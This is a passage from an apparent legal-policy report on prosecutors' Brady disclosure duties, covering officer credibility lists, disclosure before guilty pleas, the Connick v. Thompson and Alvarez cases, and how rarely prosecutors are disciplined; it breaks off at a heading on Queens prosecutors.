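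Gershowitz also found that most prosecutors get little training on *Brady*. Law schools teach them little about it, and many offices train new staff only once. Senior prosecutors are also leaving more often, and the colleagues who take over their cases may not know which detective keeps his notes in a separate folder.

The number of police forces adds to the difficulty. Moran (2022) points out in *Brady Lists* that many prosecutors work with large numbers of officers from several agencies. A prosecutor who has a good arrangement with the city police may still know little about how a small-town force or the sheriff's office stores its reports.

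Gershowitz's cases can show how accidental violations happen, but not what share of violations are accidental. Overwork is also not a convincing explanation for *Kyles*, a death penalty case that the state tried twice and in which the prosecutor had questioned the informant himself. Gershowitz's account fits better when a busy prosecutor has no particular reason to suspect that anything is missing.

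### An officer's own record

Some of the most useful evidence about a police witness comes from cases unrelated to the defendant. Moran describes an Arizona murder prosecution that rested on the testimony of one officer. Judges in at least four earlier cases had found that he lied under oath, and his supervisors had once suspended him for lying. Prosecutors did not disclose the suspension. New Hampshire's highest court overturned a murder conviction in 1995 because the defence had not received the personnel file of an officer who was responsible for the investigation and whose colleagues had called him a liar.

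A prosecutor could read the whole case file without finding records like these. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Jonathan Abel argues that the Supreme Court developed its disclosure rules with the defendant's own case file in mind, which makes them hard to apply to what he calls "unrelated-case material".

Some federal appeals courts have limited prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence held by the police. One refused to assume that prosecutors know of all alleged police misconduct, because they would then have to run background checks on everyone who worked on a case. Federal courts also disagree about whether anyone must search personnel files. In the western states, prosecutors must have the files examined if the defence asks. Two other appeals courts have refused to overturn convictions over unsearched files unless the defendant could show that the files contained favourable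 evidence, which is difficult for a defendant who has never seen them.

In *Brady's Blind Spot*, Abel goes further and challenges the idea that police and prosecutors form a single team. State laws and local policies bar some prosecutors from seeing police personnel files, while other prosecutors could look at the files but don't. According to the article, the head of Oregon's association of district attorneys objected that a duty to search would require the government to "pry into everyone's life".

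Events in California support Abel. The union representing Los Angeles sheriff's deputies sued to stop the department from giving prosecutors the names of officers with credibility problems. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the department could share them. More recently, Bennett (2026) reported in *Defense attorney* on a court filing alleging that Long Beach police had known for years about an officer's 2022 battery conviction in Georgia without telling prosecutors.

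Abel's criticism is not a good reason to abandon the *Kyles* rule, although it makes the rule look optimistic. If prosecutors were not responsible for what the police know, police forces would have even less reason to tell them. Moran accepts the rule and focuses on how prosecutors could follow it.

### How Brady lists work

A Brady list, also called a Giglio list or a do-not-call list, is a prosecutor's record of police officers whose credibility problems she may have to disclose. When a listed officer is due to testify, the prosecutor can check what she needs to tell the defence.

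Many offices started a list after an embarrassment. Los Angeles prosecutors created theirs in 2002, after courts had overturned more than 100 convictions in a police corruption scandal. Seattle prosecutors created theirs after defence lawyers repeatedly surprised them in court with misconduct records obtained through public records requests.

Prosecutors commonly list officers because of criminal convictions, a judge's finding that an officer lied, or an internal finding of dishonesty or evidence tampering. A Massachusetts prosecutor listed 27 officers from one police force after an outside investigator concluded that they had falsified time sheets. The chief prosecutor in St. Louis added 22 officers over racist Facebook posts, which could suggest bias against some defendants. Other offices list only officers with convictions or a history of dishonesty.

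In some offices a committee of prosecutors reviews the evidence. Los Angeles requires clear and convincing proof of misconduct. Many other offices wait for the police to report their own officers, which one Ohio prosecutor described as "kind of an honor system".

Listed officers can still testify, although some prosecutors refuse to call them. Gustafson reported in *DUTY TO DISCLOSE* (December 2026) that the district attorney in Fond du Lac County, Wisconsin, would never prosecute another case investigated by one listed former detective. The detective's involvement had already affected how the county prosecuted a child's killing.

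### State laws and officers' appeals

Moran found laws on Brady lists in only three states in 2022. By September 2026, 11 states had them, according to City Journal's *It's Too Easy for Prosecutors to Blacklist Cops*. Its two writers work for the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund, which takes the side of police officers. The laws differ greatly in what they require.

| State | Main provisions |
|---|---|
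| Colorado | Prosecutors must publish their policies for recording and disclosing officers' credibility problems and for removing names |
| Arizona | Officers get at least ten days' notice and a chance to object or appeal; police forces may not use a listing in decisions to hire or fire |
| California | Police forces may not punish an officer solely for being on a list |
| Tennessee | Officers may see the evidence against them but may not sue to get off the list |
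| Nebraska | Officers may appeal but have no right to see the evidence |

Elsewhere, an officer who objects to being listed usually depends on the prosecutor's goodwill. A federal trial court has held that prosecutors have absolute immunity for the decision to list an officer, so officers cannot sue them for damages over it.

Officers also try to keep the underlying records private. In Wisconsin, a former officer sued his old employer to stop it from releasing his disciplinary records to the television station TMJ4 and others, as Jordan, Gustafson and Campos (2026) reported in *Former Grafton officer sues to block TMJ4 from obtaining disciplinary records*.

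Arizona's ten-day notice period can delay disclosure to defendants. A representative of the state's largest prosecutor's office warned that the office could not send out information about an officer until the period had passed. A better law would let the prosecutor tell the defence at once and hear the officer's objections afterwards.

### How many offices keep a list

In the widest survey, in 2019, *USA Today* and its partners requested records from about 1,400 prosecutors' offices. Moran reports that 443 replied: 316 (71%) said they kept no list, 48 said they had no officers to report, 27 refused to provide records, and 52 supplied a list. The share without a list may be lower among the offices that did not reply, since an office without a list can answer more easily than one with names to protect.

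Surveys of single states have been more complete.

| State | Year | Prosecutors' offices | Offices with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2020 | 22 | 22 |
| Oregon | 2020 | 36 | 19 |
| Utah | 2020 | 29 | 8 |
| Iowa | 2019 | 99 | 9 |
| Connecticut | 2020 | 13 | 0 |

In Utah, another 12 offices said they had no officers to put on a list. Some prosecutors in other states told reporters that they didn't need a list. A prosecutor in a small Ohio county thought he would hear about any problems anyway. One in Iowa said that in 32 years nobody had ever asked him to disclose favourable evidence about an officer, though prosecutors have to disclose it even if nobody asks.

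A prosecutor's list may be incomplete. Iowa's nine lists contained at least 22 officers in total, while Baltimore's list alone grew from 15 names in 2008 to more than 530 11 years later. Police honesty is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so the length of a list probably depends more on how hard prosecutors look and what they count.

The newest figures come from Illinois. In November 2026, *Brady List*, an investigation by the Chicago journalism organisation Invisible Institute, reported that prosecutors' files named more than 1,000 officers in the state. Officers with credibility problems had testified in court at least 1,700 times. Prosecutors also seemed unaware of dozens of officers with troubling histories, according to WGLT's *Illinois police with credibility issues have arrested hundreds of people* (2026).

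Not all of the 1,700 court appearances were necessarily violations. Prosecutors may have told the defence about some of the officers, and in other cases the officer's honesty may not have mattered. The officers missing from the files are stronger evidence of a problem, because prosecutors cannot disclose a history they do not know about. The reporters probably missed some officers as well, since they could not see every police force's internal records.

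Reporters have found similar gaps in Milwaukee. Prosecutors there added an officer to their list nine years after his criminal conviction, and only after TMJ4 asked why he was missing, according to the University of St. Thomas' *In the News*. Two other Milwaukee officers were not on the list even though a judge had found them not credible, according to a separate University of St. Thomas item.

A new prosecutor can also weaken an existing system. In *When Chicago police officers can’t be trusted on the witness stand* (August 2026), Austin reported that experts believed Cook County's chief prosecutor had weakened policies for dealing with officers with credibility problems since taking office in 2024.

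### The police unions' case

Police officers and their unions complain that it is too easy to get on a list and too hard to get off. An officer who cannot testify is of limited use to a police force, so a listing can end a career. City Journal supports the complaint with a survey of 50 large prosecutors' offices. Thirty allowed listings based on allegations that were pending or that investigators had not upheld, and 80% specified no standard of proof.

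In 2021 two sheriff's lieutenants in Fairfax County, Virginia, criticised the chief prosecutor and his deputy for their behaviour towards courthouse security guards. The deputy then put both lieutenants on a Brady list for making misleading statements. An internal investigation by the sheriff's office cleared them, but they were still listed five years later. A prosecutor should not decide whether to list someone who has just filed a report about him.

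Other examples are less persuasive. A Phoenix officer was listed for signing an attendance sheet on behalf of her husband, who never turned up. She had signed a false record, and a defence lawyer could reasonably ask her about it, even if the listing may seem petty. A better example of a listing with little bearing on honesty is that of a Nevada officer who returned a broken coffee maker to a shop while on duty.

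The unions have a weaker case when they object to prosecutors acting on unproven allegations. Evidence can help the defence without proving that an officer lied, and a defendant could be in prison before the police finish investigating a complaint. The objection is much stronger when a prosecutor publishes the allegation or refuses to work with the officer again.

Moran's and the unions' criticisms can both be true of the same list. Without rules for collecting and checking the information, prosecutors can miss a convicted officer and list another over a coffee maker. Moran wants every office to at least keep a list, though she accepts that some readers will see lists as cover for a disclosure system that does not work. Clearer criteria and a right to appeal would address many of the unions' complaints, but they would do little about missing names unless police forces also had to report misconduct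 to prosecutors.

Even a careful investigation may not settle whether an officer lied. Jordan and Campos reported in *DUTY TO DISCLOSE* (November 2026) that two Wisconsin counties had flagged a police officer in the village of Waterford. One county's district attorney had concluded that she was untruthful during an investigation involving her adult son, but two agencies disagreed about whether she had lied. A prosecutor can give the defence both agencies' conclusions without deciding which is right.

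## Disclosure before a guilty plea

Prosecutors usually consult a Brady list when an officer is due to testify, but in most cases the defendant pleads guilty and no officer testifies. Daughety and Reinganum cite Justice Department data showing that 88% of federal defendants accept a plea offer and that pleas account for about 97% of federal convictions. They found no comparable data for all fifty states. A right to favourable evidence that applied only at trial would protect few defendants. Bibas adds that defendants need this evidence most during plea bargaining.

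### The waiver in Angela Ruiz's plea offer

Immigration agents found 30 kilograms of marijuana in Angela Ruiz's luggage. Federal prosecutors in southern California offered her their standard "fast track" bargain. If she gave up an indictment, a trial and an appeal, they would recommend taking six months off the usual sentence of 18 to 24 months. The agreement said they had handed over any known information establishing her innocence and would continue to do so. But she had to waive her right to impeachment evidence about informants and other witnesses, and to information supporting any affirmative defence, which could excuse her even if she had carried the drugs.

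Ruiz refused to waive any right to impeachment evidence, and the prosecutors withdrew their plea offer. She pleaded guilty anyway and asked for the shorter sentence they had offered, which the judge denied. A federal appeals court ruled that she was entitled to the impeachment evidence before a plea agreement and could not waive that right. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose material impeachment evidence before a plea agreement.

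Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that impeachment evidence matters to the fairness of a trial, while a plea need only be voluntary and sufficiently informed. Courts had long upheld pleas by defendants who misunderstood their situation. How much impeachment evidence would help a defendant was largely a matter of chance, since it depended on what she already knew about the prosecution's case. Breyer weighed this small benefit against the danger of exposing informants and the burden of preparing cases more fully before bargaining. He suggested that requiring disclosure might force the government to give up its heavy reliance on pleas in 90% or more of federal cases.

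Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the usefulness of the evidence was irrelevant, because *Brady* was meant to prevent unfair trials. His reasoning seems to mean that prosecutors need not disclose exculpatory evidence before a plea either. Breyer's reasoning does not necessarily go that far, because evidence of innocence is more likely to help a defendant decide whether to plead guilty. But Breyer's argument that impeachment evidence is of uncertain use is weak in a case like *Giglio*, where a defendant who knew about the key witness's deal might well have gone to trial.

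### Whether prosecutors may withhold evidence of innocence

Ruiz's agreement required prosecutors to give her any evidence of innocence, so the Court did not have to decide whether prosecutors may withhold such evidence before a plea. The leading ruling against defendants is *Alvarez v. City of Brownsville* (2018), from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

In 2005, George Alvarez, a 17-year-old special education student, scuffled with an officer in the Brownsville jail. The officer said Alvarez had grabbed his throat and thigh. Jail cameras recorded the struggle, and a sergeant watched the videos for an internal review of the officer's use of force. The detective investigating Alvarez for assault knew the jail had cameras but never asked for a recording. Alvarez's lawyer read the prosecution's file, which did not contain the videos, and Alvarez pleaded guilty.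 He received a suspended eight-year sentence but went to prison after failing to complete a treatment programme.

The videos surfaced about four years later in an unrelated lawsuit. Texas's highest criminal court declared Alvarez "actually innocent", and a federal jury awarded him $2 million against the city. The Fifth Circuit threw out the award. It held that no city policy had caused the nondisclosure, and it declined to overturn its earlier rulings that defendants have no constitutional right to Brady evidence before a guilty plea. Two of the 13 judges who ruled for the city would not have decided the guilty-plea question.

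One of the 13, Edith Jones, doubted that Alvarez was a good example of an innocent man pleading guilty. She wrote that the video shown to the state courts had omitted more than 30 seconds in which Alvarez argued with officers and resisted their instructions. His lawyer at that stage and the district attorney, who had not contested the claim, later became defendants in a bribery case. Her doubts limit what the case can show about wrongful convictions, but they don't affect whether a defendant should see a recording of the alleged crime before pleading guilty to it.

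Other federal appeals courts have mostly discussed the question without settling it.

| Appeals court | Position on exculpatory evidence before a plea |
|---|---|
| First | Called extending *Brady* to plea negotiations an "unprecedented expansion" (2010) |
| Second | Said the reasoning in *Ruiz* could apply to exculpatory evidence too (2010) |
| Fourth | Called *Brady* a trial right but did not decide the question (2010) |
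| Fifth | No constitutional right (2009, reaffirmed in 2018) |
| Seventh | Thought hiding known innocence would very likely violate due process (2003), but said in 2021 that it had not decided |
| Ninth | Has considered Brady challenges to pleas, without a direct ruling since *Ruiz* |
| Tenth | Allowed a claim over a plea made on the day jury selection was due to begin, in an unpublished ruling that does not bind later courts (2005) |

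The federal circuits are less firmly divided over a right to Brady disclosure before a guilty plea than Falk's count in *Brady Rights in a System of Pleas* suggests. Falk lists the First, Fourth and Fifth Circuits against the right and the Seventh and Tenth in favour. But The New Republic reported that Judge Gregg Costa, dissenting in *Alvarez*, said no other federal appeals court had held what the Fifth Circuit had. Falk expects the Ninth Circuit to recognise the right if asked directly. In *United States v. Delemus*, that court considered whether nondisclosure had made a plea invalid, but ruled against the defendant.

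State courts can go further. West Virginia's highest court held in 2015 that defendants have a constitutional right to exculpatory evidence during plea negotiations. In a Wisconsin case described by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), the prosecution had not disclosed a relationship that bore on the lead investigator's credibility. The appeals court agreed that *Brady* did not apply to plea negotiations but considered the state's discovery statute separately.

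The U.S. Supreme Court has twice declined to settle the question, refusing to hear Alvarez's case in 2019 and Troy Mansfield's in 2022. A grand jury indicted Mansfield in 1992 for sexual offences against a child, and he pleaded guilty in Williamson County, Texas, the county that wrongly convicted Michael Morton. In the Fifth Circuit's *Mansfield v. Williamson Cty*, he argued that prosecutors had lied to his lawyer during plea negotiations, but the county relied on *Alvarez* and won.

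### Whether the defendant would have refused the plea

If a defendant can challenge his guilty plea over withheld evidence, courts have to adapt the *Bagley* test, because there was no verdict that the evidence could have changed. In 1998, before *Ruiz*, a Virginia appeals court asked whether the nondisclosure had probably influenced the defendant's decision to plead guilty. That depends on the plea offer as well as the evidence.

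Suppose a defendant expects ten years in prison if a jury convicts him, thinks the chance of conviction is 65%, and cares only about minimizing his average time in prison. He would serve 6.5 years on average if he went to trial, so he accepts any plea offer below that. The table shows what he would do if he learned about the withheld evidence.

| Evidence disclosed | Chance of conviction | Average sentence from going to trial | Six-year offer | Three-year offer |
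|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 6.5 years | Accepts | Accepts |
| Minor item | 57% | 5.7 years | Refuses | Accepts |
| Major item | 35% | 3.5 years | Refuses | Accepts |

The minor item would probably be immaterial after a trial, since it lowers the chance of conviction by only eight percentage points, but it would change his response to the six-year offer. The major item could easily overturn a jury's verdict, yet he would still accept the three-year offer. A prosecutor with a weak case can therefore protect a nondisclosure from challenge by making a generous offer. In Mansfield's case, one of the prosecutors later called the recommended punishment "unusually light".

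Asking only whether the defendant would have gone to trial also leaves out the effect of disclosure on plea bargaining. A defendant who knew about the major item of undisclosed evidence might have demanded two years instead of three. *Structuring Pre-Plea Criminal Discovery* (McConkie, 2014) notes that guilty defendants also plead without information that could have affected their agreed sentence.

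In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Dashawn Garrett* (2025), the defendant won without a Brady claim. Police in North Carolina had arranged drug purchases from a man they thought was Gregory McDuffie, and learned he was Garrett only when they arrested him. They then obtained a search warrant without telling the judge about the mistake. The prosecution's court papers also referred to a single informant when there had been two, one of them paid and new to the work. While Garrett's motion to exclude evidence was pending, the government sent the defence 775 pages that revealed this. He withdrew the motion, pleaded guilty and received 20 years. His co-defendant later raised the new information, and the government dropped all charges against him.

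The judges voted two to one to set aside Garrett's plea as involuntary because a reasonable defendant who knew the facts would not have pleaded guilty. A court can set aside a plea on this ground only if the government's conduct before the plea was "egregiously impermissible" and affected the defendant's decision. Unlike a Brady claim, this argument would be little help to a defendant whose prosecutor had overlooked a document.

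### What lawyers in Virginia and North Carolina reported

*Two Models of Pre-Plea Discovery in Criminal Cases* (Turner and Redlich, 2016) is the fullest comparison of disclosure before pleas. It reports a survey of 192 prosecutors and 445 defence lawyers in the neighbouring states of North Carolina and Virginia. North Carolina gives felony defendants early access to the prosecution's file, while Virginia at the time did not require prosecutors to hand over police reports or witness statements before trial unless they were exculpatory. The table gives the share of lawyers who said prosecutors always disclosed each type of evidence before a plea.

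| Evidence | Virginia prosecutors | North Carolina prosecutors | Virginia defence lawyers | North Carolina defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports | 44% | 99% | 28% | 89% |
| Witness statements | 35% | 99% | 11% | 62% |
| Exculpatory evidence the prosecutor holds | 99% | 97% | 35% | 46% |
| Impeachment evidence the prosecutor holds | 97% | 89% | 14% | 19% |

The first two rows are the most reliable, because both sides can recognise a police report and both describe a large difference between the states. The last two depend on what each lawyer considers favourable. Turner and Redlich suggest that prosecutors were thinking of evidence they had already recognised as exculpatory, while defence lawyers included items prosecutors had not recognised. Defence lawyers were also partly guessing, because they could not count evidence they never saw.

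Some of the lawyers also considered hypothetical cases in which a video clearly showed the attacker's face, which arguably made other evidence immaterial. In one, a key eyewitness had at first failed to pick out the defendant from photographs. Among prosecutors, 90% in Virginia and 97% in North Carolina said they would disclose this before a plea, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only 51% of Virginia defence lawyers expected prosecutors to do so, compared with 76% in North Carolina. Virginia prosecutors were more likely to say they would disclose a witness's old fraud conviction (80%, compared with 56% in North Carolina). Some North Carolina lawyers explained that the defence could look it up.

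The survey was voluntary, and fewer than one in five prosecutors in either state completed it. Virginia was also considering broader disclosure rules at the time, so prosecutors who opposed the change had a reason to present their existing practice favourably.

Few lawyers in either state reported formal waivers like the one in *Ruiz*. In Virginia, 6 of 127 prosecutors said they had negotiated one in the past year, as did 4 of 81 in North Carolina. Some Virginia defence lawyers described an informal version, in which a prosecutor would withdraw a good offer if the defence asked for discovery.

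### Innocent people and plea offers

Some innocent people plead guilty. Turner and Redlich cite data from the National Registry of Exonerations showing that 210 of the 1,575 exonerated people listed as of April 2016 (13%) had pleaded guilty. Officials had failed to disclose exculpatory evidence in at least 21 of those 210 cases (10%), far below the 44% that Gross and colleagues found for exonerations of all kinds. Withheld evidence may matter less when defendants plead guilty, or people may be less likely to discover it because a plea leaves no trial transcript to compare with the police file.

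*Unintelligent Decision-Making* (Luna and Redlich, 2020) tested whether disclosure changes plea decisions. The study asked 100 people recruited from a university to play a defendant charged with robbery, burglary and wounding. Half played a guilty defendant and half an innocent one. A guilty plea would bring two to five years in prison, while a trial carried a 65% chance of conviction and a likely sentence of 10 to 17 years if convicted. Half of each group read the whole file, including evidence pointing to the victim's estranged wife. The others read interviews with that evidence blacked out.

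| Participants | Accepted with the full file | Accepted with the partial file |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 14 of 25 (56%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Innocent | 1 of 25 (4%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| All | 15 of 50 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The ten-point overall difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 19 points. But participants with the full file thought the evidence against them was weaker, and put their chance of conviction at 53%, compared with 64% among those without it. Luna and Redlich found that disclosure affected decisions indirectly, through these perceptions.

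The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether disclosure protects the innocent, because only two innocent participants accepted the offer. Turning down a plea is much easier for a student in a laboratory than for someone who has been in jail for weeks. Participants could also see from the blacked-out passages that something was missing, while Alvarez had no such warning. If the result for guilty participants is real, it points to a drawback of disclosure, since misleading evidence about another suspect may encourage guilty people to hold out for a trial.

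### Arguments over earlier disclosure

Defendants often know whether they are guilty, which is one objection to earlier disclosure, but an innocent defendant may not know whether he can prove his innocence. Alvarez was present at the scuffle but did not know that his lawyer could have shown a jury the video. A defendant may also be unsure of the facts, for example if he was drunk or someone planted drugs in his car.

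Judge Stephen Higginson made a more practical argument in *Alvarez*. If prosecutors had to search police files before every plea, offers might come later, while defendants who wanted to plead guilty quickly waited in jail. The search might also turn up evidence for further charges. He thought defendants already had substantial safeguards, since defence lawyers must investigate and judges must confirm that the facts support a plea. The delay is a legitimate concern, especially in minor cases where a defendant could spend longer awaiting disclosure than serving his sentence. The safeguards are less convincing, because a lawyer and a judge can both do their jobs without learning of a video that the police have not disclosed.

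Witness safety is the most serious objection. One Virginia prosecutor told Turner and Redlich that a defendant had copied a recording of a drug purchase and played it to other suspects. Three people then tracked down the informant, killed him and shot his wife in the head. About 47% of Virginia prosecutors named witness intimidation as a major disadvantage of opening their files, compared with 10% of those in North Carolina, who had worked under such a system for years. The lower figure suggests that the danger is usually manageable, though it does not measure how many witnesses came to harm. Brown also argues in *Discovery* that states with broader rules can manage the risks, citing their experience.

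A constitutional duty to disclose exculpatory evidence before a plea might change federal prosecutors' practice less than the objections imply. McConkie says they routinely hand over most of what the defence needs, and under Justice Department policy they should disclose exculpatory information reasonably promptly after finding it. But according to NACDL's *A Plea for Brady*, the department told the Fifth Circuit in 2017 that defendants had no constitutional right to this information before pleading guilty. Such a right would matter most when a prosecutor ignored the policy. Sanders, in *Exculpatory Evidence Pre-plea without Extending Brady*, thinks Supreme Court precedent probably rules out the right and proposes treating nondisclosure as a kind of fraud under contract law instead.

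The case for disclosing exculpatory evidence before a plea is stronger than the case for disclosing all impeachment evidence, because exculpatory evidence is more likely to stop an innocent person from pleading guilty. The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. In an experiment by Luna and Redlich, people playing prosecutors withheld more exculpatory evidence after learning about *Ruiz*, although the ruling covers only impeachment evidence and information about affirmative defences.

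Alvarez's lawyer read the prosecutor's file before the plea, so earlier access to it would not have been enough. Alvarez needed a rule that also required the police to hand over the videos.

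## How often prosecutors are sued, disciplined or prosecuted

George Alvarez sued the city whose police had kept the jail videos. If a prosecutor had deliberately hidden them, Alvarez could not have recovered damages from that prosecutor. The prosecutor could have faced professional discipline or criminal charges, but both are rare.

### Absolute immunity

The bar on suing prosecutors comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976). Paul Imbler was on death row in California for murder when his prosecutor, Richard Pachtman, wrote to the governor about new evidence. The evidence supported Imbler's alibi and suggested the main witness was less trustworthy than he had seemed. A federal court later set the conviction aside, and Imbler sued Pachtman, accusing him of knowingly using false testimony and suppressing favourable evidence.

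The Court held that prosecutors have absolute immunity from damages for starting a prosecution and presenting the state's case. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that many defendants would blame the prosecutor for their conviction and sue. Prosecutors would have to defend old decisions instead of handling new cases, and fear of a lawsuit might affect whom they charged and which witnesses they called. Judges might also hesitate to overturn a conviction if doing so exposed a prosecutor to damages. Powell admitted that immunity would leave "the genuinely wronged defendant without civil redress" against a dishonest prosecutor, but noted that the prosecutor could still face criminal charges or lose his licence. The case for immunity therefore depends partly on how often that happens.

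Justice Byron White agreed that Pachtman should win but thought immunity should not cover withheld evidence. He reasoned that immunity for false testimony brings more evidence into court, because prosecutors who feared being sued might not call a truthful witness whose account they doubted. Immunity for withholding evidence would have the opposite effect, he argued, because it removes a reason to disclose. Two other justices joined White, but his view did not prevail.

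In *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009), the Court extended the immunity to supervisors. Thomas Goldstein had spent 24 years in prison for a California murder after a jail informant falsely denied receiving benefits for his testimony. Goldstein sued the former head of the Los Angeles prosecutors' office and his chief deputy for failing to train their staff or set up a system for sharing information about informants. The Court had suggested such procedures in *Giglio*. The justices unanimously ruled against Goldstein because these management tasks were closely connected with conducting trials.

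Prosecutors have only a weaker protection, called qualified immunity, when they act as investigators or talk to the press. Police officers also have only qualified immunity, which a plaintiff can overcome by showing that the officer violated a clearly established right. A defendant may therefore be able to sue a detective who hid a witness statement from the prosecutor, but not a prosecutor who received the statement and hid it from the defence.

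### John Thompson's case against the New Orleans office

A wronged defendant can also try to sue the office. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a local government is liable for its own policies and customs, but not simply because one of its employees violated someone's rights. Some states treat local prosecutors as state officials, which can rule out this kind of claim. *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how hard these claims are to win.

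In December 1984 someone shot Raymond Liuzza dead outside his home in New Orleans. The police arrested John Thompson. The victims of an unrelated attempted robbery saw his photograph in the newspaper and identified him as their attacker. Prosecutors tried the robbery first, partly because a conviction would make it risky for Thompson to testify at the murder trial.

The robber had left blood on one victim's trousers, and two days before the robbery trial a prosecutor received a laboratory report showing that the blood was type B. Nobody gave the report to the defence. On the first day of the trial, Gerry Deegan, one of the trial prosecutors, took the bloodstained cloth out of the police property room and never turned it over to the court. The jury convicted Thompson of attempted armed robbery. At the murder trial a few weeks later he did not testify, because the prosecution could have told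 the jury about the robbery conviction, and he was sentenced to death.

Deegan learned in 1994 that he was dying and told a friend, former prosecutor Michael Riehlmann, that he had hidden the blood evidence. Riehlmann told no one for five years. In 1999, about a month before Thompson's execution date, an investigator for his lawyers found the laboratory report in the police crime laboratory's files. Thompson's blood was type O. A court threw out the robbery conviction, and in 2002 a Louisiana appeals court overturned the murder conviction because the robbery case had kept him from testifying. A second jury acquitted him of murder after 35 minutes. He had spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row.

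Thompson sued the office of the district attorney, Harry Connick. The jury found that Connick had been deliberately indifferent to an obvious need to train his prosecutors, but did not accept that an office policy had caused the violation. It awarded Thompson $14 million. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award by five votes to four.

### Whether earlier violations gave Connick notice

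Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a plaintiff ordinarily has to show a pattern of similar violations, because otherwise a supervisor may not realise that his office's training is inadequate. Louisiana courts had overturned four convictions over Brady violations by Connick's office in the ten years before the robbery trial. Thomas thought these could not have put Connick on notice, because none involved a laboratory report or other physical or scientific evidence.

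Thompson argued that he did not need to show a pattern of violations because the need for training was obvious. The Court had suggested that a city could be liable after a single shooting if it armed its police without teaching them when they could use deadly force. Thomas replied that prosecutors, unlike new police officers, have been to law school, passed a bar examination and accepted a professional duty to keep learning.

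Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, disagreed that this was a single incident, counting at least five prosecutors who had helped withhold evidence across the two trials. At the murder trial, for example, the defence did not know that an eyewitness had described a man six feet tall with close-cut hair. Thompson was five feet eight and had a large Afro. Ginsburg also cited testimony that the office gave prosecutors little or no training on *Brady*, and that Connick misunderstood the rule and had stopped reading court opinions after taking office.

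Thomas's requirement of similarity seems too narrow. A prosecutor who learned from one of the four earlier cases to disclose a witness's statement would have learned the rule that also applied to the blood report. The requirement also doesn't account for how slowly violations come to light. Connick's office tried Curtis Kyles only months before Thompson, but the Supreme Court did not find a violation in Kyles's case until 1995. If courts take ten years on average to grant relief, as Garrett and colleagues found, a pattern of rulings shows how an office behaved a decade earlier.

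Justice Antonin Scalia argued more persuasively against Thompson that a training session would probably not have stopped Deegan, who hid the evidence on purpose. But training might have led one of the other prosecutors who knew about the blood test to ask where the result was.

### How often prosecutors are disciplined

State bar authorities can reprimand, suspend or disbar a prosecutor. But Garrett and colleagues report that judges almost never referred the prosecutor to the bar in the 81 cases from 2015 to 2019 in which courts found a Brady violation.

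In the National Registry's study of the first 2,400 exonerations, prosecutors had committed misconduct in about 30% of cases, or roughly 720. Of those, 4% led to discipline of any kind, or about 29 cases in 30 years. The rate was 19% for misconduct by police officers and 47% for misconduct by forensic analysts.

Older tallies found even less discipline. In the *Chicago Tribune* in 1999, Armstrong and Possley identified 381 homicide convictions nationwide that courts had thrown out since 1963 because prosecutors concealed evidence of innocence or presented evidence they knew to be false. *Preventable Error* (Ridolfi and Possley, 2010) compared court findings in California with the state bar's public discipline records. *Prosecutorial Oversight* (Innocence Project and partners, 2016) provided a similar count for five states.

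| Where and when | What the researchers counted | Cases | Known discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1963–1999 | Homicide convictions overturned for concealed or false evidence | 381 | No prosecutor disbarred |
| California, 1997–2009 | Misconduct findings in which researchers could identify the prosecutor | About 600 | 6 prosecutors |
| Five states, 2004–2008 | Misconduct findings | 660 | 1 prosecutor |
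| United States, exonerations from 1989 to early 2019 | Exonerations involving misconduct by prosecutors | About 720 | 4% of cases |

The middle two rows cover misconduct of every kind, including improper remarks to the jury, and judges considered most of it harmless. Bar authorities may also have reprimanded some prosecutors privately, and many Brady violations are accidents that do not deserve punishment. But even if only one in five of the California findings deserved punishment, the six disciplined prosecutors would be about 5% of those who deserved it.

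The numbers are low for several reasons. Bar authorities mostly act on complaints, and defence lawyers may not want to accuse a prosecutor they will soon have to negotiate with. Model Rule 3.8(d) covers only evidence the prosecutor knew about, and that knowledge is hard to prove years later. Judges can decide a Brady claim without determining whether the prosecutor knew about the evidence, so the bar often has to investigate that from the beginning.

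Discipline can also miss the person most responsible. In Thompson's case, the Louisiana Supreme Court publicly reprimanded Riehlmann, who had not worked on the prosecution, for waiting five years to report Deegan's confession.

### Criminal charges and overturned convictions

At least three American prosecutors have gone to jail over hidden evidence. Nifong served a day and Anderson a few days, both for contempt of court. Karen Plants of Detroit received six months for misconduct in office after she let witnesses at a cocaine trial lie to conceal a paid informant.

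There seems to be no official count, so other cases may exist. The director of criminal justice at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told NPR that the number of prosecutors ever charged with lying to put people in prison was "slim to none" (Diaz, 2026, *DOJ wants to shield its lawyers from outside scrutiny*). In 1999 three former Illinois prosecutors and four sheriff's officers were acquitted of framing Rolando Cruz, who had been on death row. In 2007 a jury acquitted a former federal prosecutor, Richard Convertino, of concealing photographs from the defence in a terrorism trial.

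Federal law makes it a crime for an official to wilfully deprive someone of a constitutional right. Other prosecutors decide whether to charge a prosecutor under this law, and they must prove wilfulness beyond a reasonable doubt. They also generally have only five years to bring charges, about half the average wait for a court to find a Brady violation.

The usual consequence of a violation is a new trial for the defendant, which has little effect on the prosecutor who caused it. By the time a court orders one, she may have retired, moved to private practice or, like Anderson, become a judge. If she is still in the office, a colleague may handle the retrial. The court's opinion may not name her. The public pays for the second trial and any compensation.

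Under the deterrence condition described earlier, the penalty has to be large enough to offset the small chance that a prosecutor will receive it. If withheld evidence has a 10% chance of being discovered, and 1% of discoveries lead to discipline, the penalty would have to be 1,000 times as large as the prosecutor's gain from withholding the evidence.

### The Queens prosecutors

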